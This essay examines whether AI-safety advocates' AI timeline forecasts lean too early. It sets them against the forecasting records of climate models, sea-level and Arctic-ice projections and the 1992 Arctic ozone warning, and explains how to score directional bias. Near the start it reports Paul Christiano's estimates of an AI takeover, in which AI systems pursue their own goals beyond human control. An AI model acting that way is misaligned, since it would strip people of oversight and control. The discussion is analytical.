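# Forecasting records of climate, population and nuclear-risk advocates, and what they suggest about bias in AI timeline forecasts

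## The question, and how a forecasting record is judged

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of capability, such as the ability to do nearly all mental work as well as a human expert. Forecasters usually give either a probability by some date or a median year, the year by which they put the chance at 50%. Company executives, academics answering surveys, entrants in forecasting tournaments and a few small research groups that work mainly on timelines all make such forecasts. Many of the most closely watched dates come from the AI safety community, the researchers, funders, campaigners and lab staff who do their work because they fear severe harm from advanced AI.

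These people are likely to believe that advanced AI is near, since someone who expected it in 2150 would probably have chosen another career. They also have an incentive to say so, since it is hard to raise money to prevent a distant danger. Critics conclude that their forecast dates are too early. Defenders reply that people often ignore good warnings. Both sides cite history to support their case.

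The critics mostly cite past predictions of catastrophe that did not come true. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) compares Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks superhuman AI would most likely kill everyone, with Paul Ehrlich, the Stanford biologist who warned half a century earlier that "sometime in the next 15 years, the end will come." The political scientist John Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, uses fears of nuclear war as his precedent. He quotes Hans Morgenthau, an eminent scholar of international relations, who declared in 1979 that the world was moving "ineluctably towards a third world war." Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues more generally that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong, and that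 working in the industry makes them less reliable as commentators. O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, suspects a financial motive, because apocalyptic talk adds to the hype that attracts capital to AI companies.

People cite climate both for and against heeding warnings about AI. A hostile newsletter article, Dossier's *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom*, lists predictions of ice-free Arctics and drowned coastal cities that did not come true by their stated dates. It also quotes the climate writer Bill McKibben, who signed a 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI and pointed to "our failure to heed the early warnings about climate change." Toggweiler (2026), in *Die Fehler beim Klimawandel dürfen wir bei der KI nicht wiederholen*, agrees with McKibben that people should not repeat the mistake with AI, arguing that researchers have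 warned about the climate for 75 years and people hindered their own response. The lesson drawn from climate therefore depends a good deal on the reference class, the set of past cases used as a guide to a new one, which could be either the dated claims made in public argument or the scientists' long-running warning.

### Christiano's three years

On 9 November 2026 the AI researcher Paul Christiano began a public lecture in Toronto with what he called his most important sentence, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years." Christiano helped invent the technique that trains chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, was head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit behind the company OpenAI. The journalist Paul Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that by a takeover Christiano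 meant that AI systems pursue goals and make the decisions, and that a person who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as one who tried to stop the US military. Christiano said it was hard to say how high the risk is, but put it at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as rapidly as possible.

A week later, Christiano gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel shorter-range forecasts (*Paul Christiano*, 2026). He put takeover within a year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk." He also saw maybe a one-in-three chance of superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at almost everything, within a year if nobody slows down. Only the second forecast is strictly an AI timeline, because the first also includes the claim that people would lose control of what they had built.

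Whether such dates tend to be too early or too late matters in practice. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can prevent theft, which he expects to take months, possibly six to 12. If safety researchers' dates are usually five years too early, the companies can probably improve their security without that pause. But even a prompt security fix might come after the danger it was meant to prevent if the dates are too late. Opponents also dispute the dates. Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026), in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, call claims of an imminent apocalypse spurious and trace the case for a significant risk to an expectation about what AI companies will soon do.

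Eli Lifland, a forecaster at a research group called the AI Futures Project, tried something like discounting short AI timelines for bias. In 2021 he assumed that people in AI safety were "selected for short timelines," and his median forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at nearly all mental work, was about 2060. A year later he wrote that he had "badly underestimated" progress on two standard tests of AI systems, and he moved his median to 2050. By January 2026 it was 2035, according to the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. These revisions don't establish that 2035 is right, but the first results he could check came in faster than he expected after he had allowed for his colleagues' bias.

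### Belief, statement and publication

"What AI safety people predict" can mean what a person believes, what that person says in public, or what a group endorses, and these can differ a lot.

*A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a dinner with an elected official. MIRI warns that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Soares urged the other guests to speak their minds, and the boldest claim any of them made was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might kill everyone, and that this could start "in as little as three years." Soares thinks that people in AI policy routinely say less than they believe. He campaigns for bluntness and his evidence is a handful of anecdotes, but it counts against the simple view that advocates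 exaggerate.

A sceptic has noticed a similar gap between what AI lab staff say in public and what they think in private. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, dismisses extinction by 2030 as a fantasy. But he credits Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning, with shedding light on what people at OpenAI and Anthropic are thinking. Coxon's posts could not have done that if lab staff already shared their private views publicly.

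Group publications are also a separate case. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) issues assessments, reports in which experts agree on a reviewed summary of the evidence, so no single author's hunch appears in them unchanged. Christiano, by contrast, sits on a board but told Patel's listeners that he spoke as a private citizen, so the 10% belongs on his record and not on OpenAI's.

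The year in the title of *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, was the authors' modal year, the single year they thought most likely. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, then had a median of 2028 for AGI, and his co-author Eli Lifland had a median of 2031. A mode can easily fall before a median. If 2027 has a 20% chance, 2028 has 15%, 2029 and 2030 have 10% each, and the other 45% is spread over later years, then 2027 is the most likely year, but the cumulative chance does not pass 50% until 2030. Several newspapers later compared the old mode with new medians, which made the authors' change of mind look bigger than it was.

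Headlines also distort forecasts. According to the subtitle of Wells's report, AI will "probably" kill most of us. But Christiano claimed that an AI accident is the most likely cause of death for most people in the room, which could be true at a 30% risk if every other cause were less likely.

### Measuring which way a record leans

Directional bias is a tendency for errors to fall on one side. A forecast's signed error is the forecast year minus the year the event happened, so a negative error means the forecast was too early. When the signed errors are averaged, early and late misses cancel, and what remains is the bias. The average absolute error ignores the signs, so it measures how far off the dates were but not in which direction. Here are five invented forecasts of five different events.

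| Forecast | Year forecast | Year it happened | Signed error (years) | Absolute error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2010 | 2020 | −10 | 10 |
| B | 2015 | 2012 | +3 | 3 |
| C | 2020 | 2026 | −6 | 6 |
| D | 2018 | 2014 | +4 | 4 |
| E | 2022 | 2023 | −1 | 1 |
| Average | | | −2 | 4.8 |

The signed errors sum to −10, so their mean is −10 / 5 = −2 years. The absolute errors sum to 24, so their mean is 24 / 5 = 4.8 years. On average, this forecaster's dates are off by nearly five years and are two years too early.

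This lean is slight. Without forecast A, the other four errors average exactly zero. Adding two years to every date changes the errors to −8, +5, −4, +6 and +1, but their average size is still 4.8 years. If someone had been exactly two years early all five times, the signed average would also be −2, but adding two years would eliminate every error. A known lean is worth correcting for when it is large and steady compared with the scatter, and five forecasts are seldom enough to establish that.

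A forecast makes an **error toward alarm** if it predicts a danger that is larger or sooner than it proved to be, and an **error toward caution** if it predicts one that is smaller or later. For an AI timeline, a date that is too early is an error toward alarm, and a date that is too late is an error toward caution.

A negative error can mean different things in different subjects, so one has to work out its direction each time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a projection has the world warming by 0.15 °C a decade and thermometers then show 0.20 °C. Forecast minus outcome is −0.05, which is negative, as it would be for an AI date that came too early. But the next full degree takes about 67 years at the projected rate and 50 at the measured rate, so the projection put the danger about 17 years too late. Understating the speed of warming is therefore an error toward caution, like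 an AI date that is too late. Predicting a famine that fails to arrive on schedule is an error in the opposite direction.

### What makes a record hard to judge

Many warnings are too vague to score. The essay *Consider chilling out in 2028* proposes that people worried about AI should rethink their focus on doom if the situation in 2028 "feels basically like it does today." The writer admits to not knowing how to define that precisely, and two people could disagree about whether the condition had been met. Survey questions can also be too vague. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who answered one survey and regretted it, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the questions left unclear what the hypothetical AI could do and when.

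Other forecasts are precise but conditional. Christiano's 50% forecast of an AI takeover by November 2029 applies if development goes ahead as rapidly as possible. If governments slow development and no takeover happens by then, the forecast has not failed, because its condition didn't hold. Such conditions are legitimate, but they also give the forecaster a convenient defence, since someone will nearly always have slowed development in some way. Climate projections are conditional on future emissions, but they are easier to judge because anyone can look up afterwards what the emissions were.

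A **self-defeating forecast** is a warning that fails because people acted on it. The usual example is the year-2000 computer bug, which caused little disruption after programmers spent years repairing date code. Anyone whose forecast failed can claim this, so the claim needs its own evidence, ideally that places which ignored the warning fared worse. Morgenthau cannot use this defense, because he also said that nothing could prevent the war. But Mueller dismisses the other forecasters too quickly. He quotes with approval a *New York Times* line that society can restrain a dangerous innovation "once it decides to," but people generally decide to do so after someone has warned them.

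Some people give AI a 10% chance of wiping out humanity within a decade, and Mueller complains that if humanity survives, they can say they were "90 percent right." For a single forecast of a rare event, he has a point. If we start out thinking that a forecaster who says 10% and another who says 1% are equally likely to be right, a decade without extinction barely changes that. They gave survival probabilities of 0.90 and 0.99, so the odds between them become 0.90 to 0.99, or about 48% to 52%. A large batch of such forecasts can be tested, because if the true chance is 10% each time, 29 independent warnings in a row will all come to nothing less than one time in 20 (0.9^29 ≈ 0.047). But human extinction doesn't offer 29 trials. And since nobody would survive to record a correct forecast, every list of past extinction forecasts consists of misses, however good the forecasters were.

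A milder version of this affects ordinary AI timeline forecasts. A forecast of AGI by 2020 has already proved wrong, but a forecast of 2070 can't be shown to be too late until AGI arrives. Until then, the only errors on record will be dates that were too early, which makes the forecasters look alarmist even if they are unbiased as a group.

Finally, spectacular failures are better known than quiet ones. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists catastrophes that never occurred, including the population bomb, peak oil and the zombie apocalypse. A list of only failures cannot show how often warnings fail, because it leaves out the warnings that came true. It also leaves out the reassurances that proved wrong. The same passage counts a 2019 warning that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions against the alarmists. Covid-19 killed 7 million by the article's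 figure, but most people would call that one of the better warnings of 2019. In the invented table, someone who quoted only forecasts A and C would report an average error of eight years toward alarm, four times the true figure.

### What the available evidence can show

Climate projections come closest to a fair test, because they are numerical and can be checked against measured temperatures. They can show bias fairly precisely, though in a field with well-understood physics and large committees. The famine forecasts of the 1960s and 1970s gave dates that have passed, and official agencies were making population and food projections in the same years, so we can compare campaigners with institutions. Nuclear forecasts are weaker evidence because the events they concern are rare, as discussed above. The Doomsday Clock, the best-known nuclear warning, has no stated probability. It can show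 how urgent its keepers want the public to feel, but not whether they were right.

All of that is evidence by analogy. Resolved questions about AI (forecasting questions whose outcomes are known) and published scenarios whose early years have passed test the dates directly. But they mostly concern test scores and other near-term milestones, and a forecaster who predicts test scores will rise later than they do can still predict AGI too early.

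## Climate projections compared with measurements

Climate modellers have published numerical projections of global temperature since 1970, so the oldest can be checked against half a century of measurements. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues made the fullest comparison with measured temperatures in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020). They looked for every early paper that gave both future temperatures and future carbon dioxide concentrations, and found 11 papers containing 14 projections. The main projection from each of the IPCC's first three reports (1990, 1996 and 2001) brought the total to 17. They also examined the 2007 report but left it out of the main count, because its projection had run for only ten years when their data ended in 2017, which is too short a time to separate warming from natural variation.

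### Warming over time and warming per unit of forcing

For the first test, Hausfather and colleagues compared each projection's rate of warming with five temperature records, from its publication to 2017 or the end of the model run, whichever came first. A projection passed if the 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero. Ten of the 17 passed, four projected too much warming, and three projected too little. Three of the seven failures came from one 1988 paper, whose lead author, James Hansen, meant his highest and lowest cases as extremes. Excluding those two cases leaves 15 projections, of which three were too warm and two too cool.

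A temperature projection combines an assumption about what people will emit with a model of how the climate responds. The second test tries to isolate the response. It uses **forcing**, the change in the planet's energy balance that results when something such as extra carbon dioxide disturbs it. Scientists measure forcing in watts per square metre, and a doubling of carbon dioxide adds about 3.7. For each projection, and for the real world, Hausfather and colleagues calculated

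warming per doubling of carbon dioxide = 3.7 × (warming ÷ increase in forcing).

On this test 14 of the 17 passed, and *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (2019), by co-author Gavin Schmidt, leads with that result. The rise from 10 to 14 probably overstates the models' accuracy a little. Each projection also received a skill score, on which 1 is perfect agreement and anything below 0 is worse than predicting no change. The average was 0.69 on both tests. Allowing for forcing helped the projections with bad emissions assumptions, but it lowered the scores of several from the early 1970s. Those models ignored the time the ocean takes to heat up, which made them too sensitive, and left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide. The two errors largely cancelled, so the projected temperatures were about right. Estimates of real forcing are also uncertain, mainly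 because of the cooling effect of airborne particles, and this widens the error bars and makes the second test easier to pass.

Still, Hausfather and colleagues found no sign that the models had systematically overestimated or underestimated warming, and their numbers bear that out.

### Hansen's 1988 projection

In June 1988 Hansen, a NASA climate scientist, told a US Senate hearing that he was 99% sure human-caused warming had already begun. His paper that year presented three scenarios. Scenario A assumed emissions that "must eventually be on the high side of reality," and scenario C assumed drastic cuts. He considered scenario B perhaps the most plausible.

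By 2017 scenario B had overestimated the warming since publication by about 54%. Its forcing had grown 27% faster than real forcing, mostly because Hansen expected more methane and halocarbons (gases such as the CFCs once used in refrigerators). Warming should be roughly proportional to forcing, so correcting the forcing lowers the ratio of projected to real warming from 1.54 to 1.54 / 1.27 ≈ 1.21. If Hansen had known future emissions exactly, his model would still have overestimated the warming by about 21%, less than half the original error.

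Scenario B passes the second test, since an excess of 21% is within the test's uncertainty. The physics does seem to have been slightly off, though. In Hansen's model, doubling carbon dioxide eventually warmed the world by 4.2 °C. RealClimate (2018), a blog by working climate scientists, estimated that a model with about 3.6 °C of warming would have matched the record better.

The overshoot has since shrunk. RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons*, updated in January 2026, puts measured warming since 1984 at 0.23 °C a decade, against 0.35 in scenario A, 0.29 in B and 0.15 in C. Scenario B's warming rate is now about 26% too high. The 54% figure used a different starting year, but several very warm recent years have also narrowed the gap. The world warms by one degree in about 34 years at scenario B's rate and in about 43 at the measured rate, so Hansen's preferred scenario was roughly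 nine years early for each degree of warming.

The emissions error counts against scenario B as a guide for planning in 1988, since the projection was too warm whatever the reason, but it counts much less against Hansen's understanding of the climate. The forecast was not self-defeating in any simple way, because CFC emissions fell largely as a result of the Montreal Protocol, which governments signed to protect the ozone layer in 1987, the year before Hansen testified.

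Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist who has spent years checking climate forecasts, accepts that nobody should fault Hansen for failing to predict energy use or policy. But he argued, including in a comment under Schmidt's account, that the temperature record up to 2007 lay outside all three scenarios, so the projection had "overshot the mark". That criticism was fair in 2008 but no longer holds, because the measured trend now falls between scenarios B and C. Pielke was still right to be wary of forecasts with several scenarios, since the forecaster can point afterwards to whichever came closest. The forcing test removes most of that freedom because it takes the forcing from measurements of the atmosphere, not from the modeller's choice of scenario.

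### Temperature projections that ran too warm

The IPCC's first report, in 1990, projected warming of about 0.3 °C a decade under "business as usual," with a range of 0.2 to 0.5. Pielke (2008), in *Verification of IPCC Temperature Forecasts 1990, 1995, 2001, and 2007*, compared the forecasts in the first four reports with temperatures to 2007. He found the 1990 forecast much too high and judged those in the next two reports good. Schmidt objected in the comments that Pielke had misread the 1990 forecast, which implied much less than 0.6 °C of warming by 2007, but he agreed that even the corrected figure was high. The IPCC had already cut its best estimate of warming by 2100 by about a third in its second report, because it now assumed lower emissions, included the cooling effect of sulphate particles and had a better account of how oceans and plants absorb carbon.

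The size of the error depends on the period measured. Pielke (2013) put observed warming at about half the 1990 prediction, but he was writing near the end of a period of slow warming. Scientists have measured warming of 0.23 °C a decade since 1984, which makes the prediction of 0.3 °C about 30% too fast. The blogger dana1981 (2012), in *Add Frame and Stone to the List of Papers*, reports that the climate scientists David Frame and Dáithí Stone found the 1990 projection accurate through 2011. The projection also passed both of Hausfather's tests, even though its forcing grew 55% faster than actual forcing. The fairest description seems to be that it was somewhat too warm, mostly because of its emissions assumption.

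Pielke made two other points that apply to forecasting records generally. First, the IPCC started its 1996 and 2001 projections in 1990, so some of the temperatures they appeared to predict were already known. He compared this to waiting until 6 p.m. to predict today's weather. Hausfather and colleagues avoided the problem by evaluating each projection only from its publication date. Second, Pielke argued that people who make predictions should not be the ones who check them. This applies to the 2020 study too, because Schmidt works at the NASA institute that built Hansen's model, although the team posted its data and code for anyone to rerun.

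The newest models have a different fault, which is that on average they warm too fast. Modelling centres run the same experiments every few years to compare results, and the average model in the round from about 2020 warms around 25% faster than measurements over the past 55 years, according to Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations*. The cause is a group of "hot models" that warm by more than 5 °C when carbon dioxide doubles. Emissions can't explain the gap, because the modellers used historical data for most of those years. The models overestimate warming more consistently in the lower atmosphere over the tropics. Roy Spencer, a climatologist and a critic of mainstream climate projections, reports in *Tropical Tropospheric Temperature Trends, 1979-2025* that all 39 models he examined warm faster there than balloons, satellites or combined weather records show.

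For its 2021 report, the IPCC developed its own assessed projections instead of giving governments the hot models' average. These projections were closer to those of the previous generation of models. So the raw output contained an error toward alarm, and the reviewers removed much of it before publication.

### Sea level and ice sheets

The best-known underestimates of climate change concern the sea. *Recent Climate Observations Compared to Projections* (Rahmstorf, Cazenave and colleagues, 2007) checked the IPCC's 2001 report against measurements since 1990. Carbon dioxide had followed the projections almost exactly, though partly because errors cancelled. Temperature was in the upper part of the projected range. But satellites showed sea level rising by 3.3 ± 0.4 mm a year from 1993 to 2006, while the IPCC's best estimate was less than 2 mm a year.

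Rahmstorf and colleagues warned that the period was short and that natural variation could account for much of the gap. Their caution proved right for temperature, which had moved back to the centre of the range when the Potsdam Institute's *Updated graphs of Rahmstorf et al. (Science 2007)* extended the comparison to 2010. Sea level, however, was still rising by 3.3 mm a year, against a best estimate of 1.9 mm. A rise of 10 cm takes about 53 years at the estimated rate and about 30 at the measured rate, so a coastal planner who relied on the best estimate would have expected it more than 20 years too late. A planner who used the whole range would have done better, because the measurements were close to the upper limit that the IPCC had set to allow for uncertainty about ice on land.

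The IPCC's earlier report, from 1996, did much better over a longer period. Its best estimate was almost 8 cm of sea-level rise over the next 30 years, and about 9 cm occurred, according to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*, a 2025 release about work by the geologist Torbjörn Törnqvist and the oceanographer Sönke Dangendorf. However, the IPCC underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 cm. If the total was only about 1 cm too low, its estimates for the other sources must have been about 1 cm too high combined. "Spot on" therefore overstates how well the report predicted the separate contributions.

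Scientists knew least about ice sheets. According to the Antarctic Environments Portal, they assessed Antarctica's contribution to sea-level rise as close to zero until the early 2000s, and some models showed the continent gaining ice. Satellite measurements of the ice sheet's mass and height then revealed sustained and growing losses. Early modellers knew little about how warm ocean water can destabilise ice from below, and Greenland's glaciers also flowed into the sea faster than they had foreseen. But ice sheets don't explain the whole gap that Rahmstorf's team found, because glaciers outside the polar regions and the expansion of warming seawater contributed most to the rapid rise in the years the team studied.

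More recent sea-level projections have mostly matched measurements. *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations* (Camargo, February 2026) tested the regional projections from the IPCC's 2013 report against satellite data for 2007 to 2022, after filtering out natural variation. The projections and measurements agreed within the 90% confidence interval across 96% of the ocean's area. For the part of the rise that comes from water added to the ocean, the projections tended to be too high, unlike earlier projections, which were too low. The World Climate Research Programme also reports that tide-gauge trends since 1970, extended to 2050, support the middle of the IPCC's latest range.

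These comparisons do not test the possibility that worries people most, a partial collapse of the Antarctic ice sheet later this century. *Without Emissions Cuts, A Real Risk of Extreme Sea-level Rise by 2100* (2026), from ICCI, a group that campaigns on ice loss, summarises an April 2026 paper in a Royal Society journal whose authors think that ice-sheet models still omit important processes and may project too little sea-level rise. They could be right. A projection can match 15 years of gradual rise and still miss an abrupt change 50 years later, so the good recent scores provide little evidence about a collapse either way.

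### Arctic summer ice, too slow and too fast

Arctic sea ice shrinks to its smallest extent each September. In models from about 2004, the September extent fell by an average of 4.5% a decade from 1979 to 2024, compared with 11% in satellite measurements. Only five of the 46 simulations showed a loss of more than 10% a decade. Schmidt, who gives these figures in RealClimate's *Predicted Arctic sea ice trends over time* (2025), calls the projections "terrible." Models from about 2012 showed an average fall of 8% a decade. In the newest models, the area of ice (a slightly different measure) falls by 11% a decade, compared with a measured 13%.

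The newest models nearly match the measured rate of ice loss, but much of that match is a fit to the past rather than a successful forecast. Their builders knew that earlier models had simulated ice loss that was too slow, and the new simulations used real greenhouse gas levels and other measured conditions up to 2014. Forecasting skill is more fairly judged by the earlier models, which projected ice loss at less than half the real rate.

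Arctic sea ice loss has also slowed since scientists first noticed the gap. England, Polvani and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal Arctic Sea Ice Loss in the Last 20 Years*, found no statistically significant decline in September ice since 2005. They searched recent large sets of simulations for similar pauses and put the chance of one over these years at nearly 20%, so the pause is consistent with the models. They attribute it mainly to natural variation offsetting much of the human-caused loss. Other studies they cite attribute part of the steep fall in the 2000s to natural variation as well. Anyone who compared models with measurements just after the record low of 2012 therefore saw an especially large mismatch.

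Arctic sea ice is still clearly in long-term decline. It reached its 2026 minimum of 4.60 million square kilometres on 12 September. According to *Arctic sea ice minimum ties for tenth lowest* (2026), from the US National Snow and Ice Data Center, this tied for the tenth lowest minimum in nearly 48 years of satellite records, and the 20 lowest have all occurred in the last 20 years. The typical minimum is now 34% below the early 1980s average, according to Thoman's *Arctic 2026 Sea Ice Minimum* (2026).

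A few individuals erred far in the other direction. In December 2007, after a record low that summer, Al Gore said in his Nobel Peace Prize lecture that summer ice could vanish within 22 years according to one study, and "in as little as 7 years" according to another. RealClimate's *But you said the ice was going to disappear in 10 years!* (2025) traces the shorter figure to Wieslaw Maslowski, who ran one of the most detailed ice models of the time. Maslowski got his date by extending the model's recent decline in ice volume in a straight line, not by simulating the future directly. Peter Wadhams, a Cambridge professor, later fitted an accelerating curve to another estimate of the ice and predicted an ice-free summer by 2015.

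At a Royal Society meeting in 2014, Schmidt asked Wadhams whether his curve had any physical basis. Wadhams said no, and kept to his date, which was then less than a year away. Scientists usually call the Arctic ice-free when less than 1 million square kilometres remain, and the 2026 minimum was more than four times that. His signed error is already at least 11 years toward alarm and is still growing. (The study behind Gore's longer figure still has about three years to run.)

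People could see at the time that the method was flawed, because the same kind of curve gave very different dates when fitted to the ice's area instead of its volume. By Schmidt's account, nearly everyone in the field was unconvinced from the start, and some bet against the extreme dates and won. He may remember his colleagues as more sceptical than they were, but a 2012 guest post on the same blog did criticise the extrapolations before they failed. He also suggests that such forecasts are to be expected when the mainstream models are not credible. That seems right, and it means the models' underestimates of ice loss probably helped the alarming dates find an audience.

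### The highest emissions scenario as a default

Another error toward alarm comes from the choice of emissions scenario, so tests of climate models don't reveal it. For its 2013 report, the IPCC used a set of scenarios that included RCP8.5, named for the 8.5 watts per square metre of forcing it reaches in 2100. Hausfather and colleagues describe it as the high-emissions extreme of the set. Many researchers who studied the damage from climate change nevertheless used it as their default scenario for a world without new climate policy. Even if such a study uses an excellent climate model, readers who take the result for a forecast will expect too much warming.

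The choice looked more reasonable at first. Pielke wrote in 2008 that real emissions were most closely following the IPCC's highest scenario of the time. Growth in fossil-fuel emissions then slowed from about 3% a year in the 2000s to about 1% in the 2010s. Earlier modellers had made the same kind of mistake. Most of the projections in the 2020 comparison overestimated carbon dioxide in the air, some by as much as 40 parts per million over the level at the time of the study.

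### Do climate scientists underestimate?

Here are the main results together. Where the periods for projection and measurement differ, the table gives both.

| Quantity | Projected | Measured | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming, Hansen's scenario B, since 1984 | 0.29 °C a decade | 0.23 °C | Alarm |
| Warming, IPCC 1990, business as usual | 0.3 °C a decade | 0.23 °C since 1984 | Alarm |
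| Warming, IPCC 2001, 1990–2010 | 0.15–0.20 °C a decade | 0.17–0.19 °C | None |
| Warming, average of newest models, past 55 years | About 25% above measured | – | Alarm |
| Sea level, IPCC 1996, over 30 years | Almost 8 cm | 9 cm | Slight caution |
| Sea level, IPCC 2001, 1993–2010 | 1.9 mm a year | 3.3 mm | Caution |
| September ice, models of about 2004 | −4.5% a decade | −11% | Caution |
| September ice, newest models | −11% a decade | −13% | Slight caution |
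| Ice-free Arctic summer, individual forecasts | Between 2013 and 2016 | Not by 2026 | Alarm |

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues give the most careful defence of the claim that climate scientists underestimate climate change in *Climate change prediction* (2013). They reviewed earlier evaluations, found "under- rather than over-prediction" and proposed that scientists err on the side of least drama, demanding more evidence for alarming conclusions than for mild ones. They also cite Pielke's finding that the IPCC's 1990 report forecast too much warming and sea-level rise, but that sea level then rose faster than the next two reports forecast. They found the IPCC's claims about hurricanes close to those of other experts.

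But Brysse and colleagues drew their evidence from a few years when the climate was changing faster than expected, and several of the evaluations they counted used much the same data. They reported that emissions were following the highest scenarios, but emissions growth later slowed. They also cited the retreat of Arctic summer ice, which then stalled, although over the whole satellite record the ice has still retreated far faster than the old models projected. Another evaluation they cited suggested that surface temperature projections had been too low, but by 2010 the trend was back in the middle of the IPCC's range. Their evidence on sea level and ice sheets has held up best. They were also right that the IPCC's projections left out the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost would release, an omission that could only lower the projected warming.

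Some climate scientists reject the claim that they have long underestimated the pace of climate change. The writer Eugene Linden made that claim in a 2019 *New York Times* article headlined "How Scientists Got Climate Change So Wrong." Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence* collects researchers' reviews of the article. Alexis Berg of Harvard wrote that warming had gone essentially as projected, "not slower, not faster," but granted that polar ice was melting faster than early predictions. Amber Kerr of the University of California, Davis, pointed to an overestimate that Linden had left out, a 1979 guess by Hansen and others that the world would warm by about 3 °C by 2035.

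The table mostly supports Berg and Kerr. The errors in temperature projections are either small or overstate warming, and a general tendency to underestimate should have appeared there first, since temperature has the longest record and the most projections. But around 2001 to 2007, the standard projections of sea level rise and ice loss were much too low, by enough to matter to anyone building on a coast, and correcting them took years of new measurements and better models. For Arctic summer ice, the direction of the error depended on who was forecasting. In the same decade, large modelling groups projected that the ice would disappear at less than half the real rate, while a few scientists extending a curve projected that it would be gone by about 2015.

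## Why climate assessments lean toward caution and individual warnings do not

Modelling groups underestimated how fast the Arctic would melt, while a few scientists in the same field overestimated it, expecting open water by about 2015. Brysse and colleagues offer an explanation for the cautious projections. They reviewed earlier evaluations of climate projections, and two of them held open-ended interviews between 2008 and 2011. Keynyn Brysse interviewed scientists who study and assess the ozone layer, and Jessica O'Reilly interviewed those who work on the West Antarctic ice sheet. The study resembles historical research, with two main cases and no statistical test.

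The team thinks scientists err on the side of least drama because they value rationality, dispassion and self-restraint, and so hold "surprising, dramatic, or alarming conclusions" to a higher standard of evidence. The team expects this of many scientists, though not of every one.

Brysse and colleagues can explain a lean toward caution only if scientists mind one kind of error more than the other. Fear of being wrong would, by itself, make scientists hedge in both directions. Reluctance to stray from colleagues' estimates, which is the economist Ross Garnaut's explanation, would keep them near the average but could leave them on either side of it. Brysse and colleagues take an example of unequal concern from statistics, where a Type 1 error is believing in an effect that isn't there and a Type 2 error is missing one that is. The usual 95% standard limits false alarms to about one in 20 tests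 where there is nothing to find, but sets no limit on missed effects.

However, a finding can be surprising without being alarming. If a study found that carbon dioxide barely warms the planet, climate scientists would be astonished but not alarmed, and their ordinary attachment to accepted results would lead them to resist it just as hard. Brysse and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, but answer that past projections were mostly too low, so scientists can't be resisting both kinds of finding equally. That answer is weaker now that temperature projections show no such pattern.

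### The Arctic ozone warning of 1992

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) carry chlorine into the stratosphere, where most of it normally sits in compounds that do not destroy ozone. Barbara Goss Levi explains in the American Institute of Physics' *Arctic Measurements Indicate the Chilly Prospect of Ozone Depletion* (1992) that when polar air cools below −78 °C, clouds form and reactions on the cloud particles free the chlorine. When the sun returns, the chlorine destroys ozone in a repeating cycle. By 1992 scientists had seen this open a hole in the ozone layer year after year over Antarctica, where winters are colder than in the Arctic.

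In January 1992 a NASA-led expedition flew a research plane from Maine into the winds that circle the North Pole. The scientists found chlorine monoxide, the form of chlorine that attacks ozone, at up to 1,500 parts per trillion, compared with a normal summer level of about 20 at middle latitudes. Over large areas there was enough to destroy at least 1% of the ozone each day.

The expedition's leaders then argued about whether to tell the public, as W. Henry Lambright recounts in a history from NASA (2023). They could wait two months for the full results, but if their fears were right, people would by then have spent weeks under a thinned ozone layer without knowing it. Scientists on an earlier Antarctic expedition had followed the rule "If we are arguing about it, it doesn't belong in a press release." This time, NASA called a press conference despite the disagreement.

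On 3 February Michael Kurylo of NASA and James Anderson of Harvard announced that a northern ozone hole was increasingly likely and that 30% of the ozone could disappear by March. "Everyone should be alarmed about this," Kurylo said. The Senate voted 96–0 to end CFC production sooner, and on 11 February President George H. W. Bush moved the American deadline from 2000 to the end of 1995.

No hole formed. Temperatures had risen in January, before the press conference, but the satellite's orbit prevented it from measuring chlorine monoxide in the region again until February. It had been cold enough for the clouds to form, on and off, over 39 days, compared with 68 in an average winter. The expedition still measured an ozone loss of about 20% at an altitude of 16 to 17 km.

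Action on the warning could not have prevented the ozone hole, because CFCs stay in the air for about a century and a law passed in February would not have changed the chemistry in March. The scientists understood the chemistry, but the weather kept a hole from forming. In the long, cold winter of 2010–11, the Arctic did develop an ozone hole comparable to those of some Antarctic years.

A *Washington Times* column accused NASA of crying wolf, the *Wall Street Journal* called the reversal a blow to the agency's credibility, and Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992) described a Senate "spooked by NASA" into a hasty vote. Melvyn Shapiro, a meteorologist at another government agency, spoke of "Chicken Little research" and said the whole issue was about money. He later had to apologise to colleagues.

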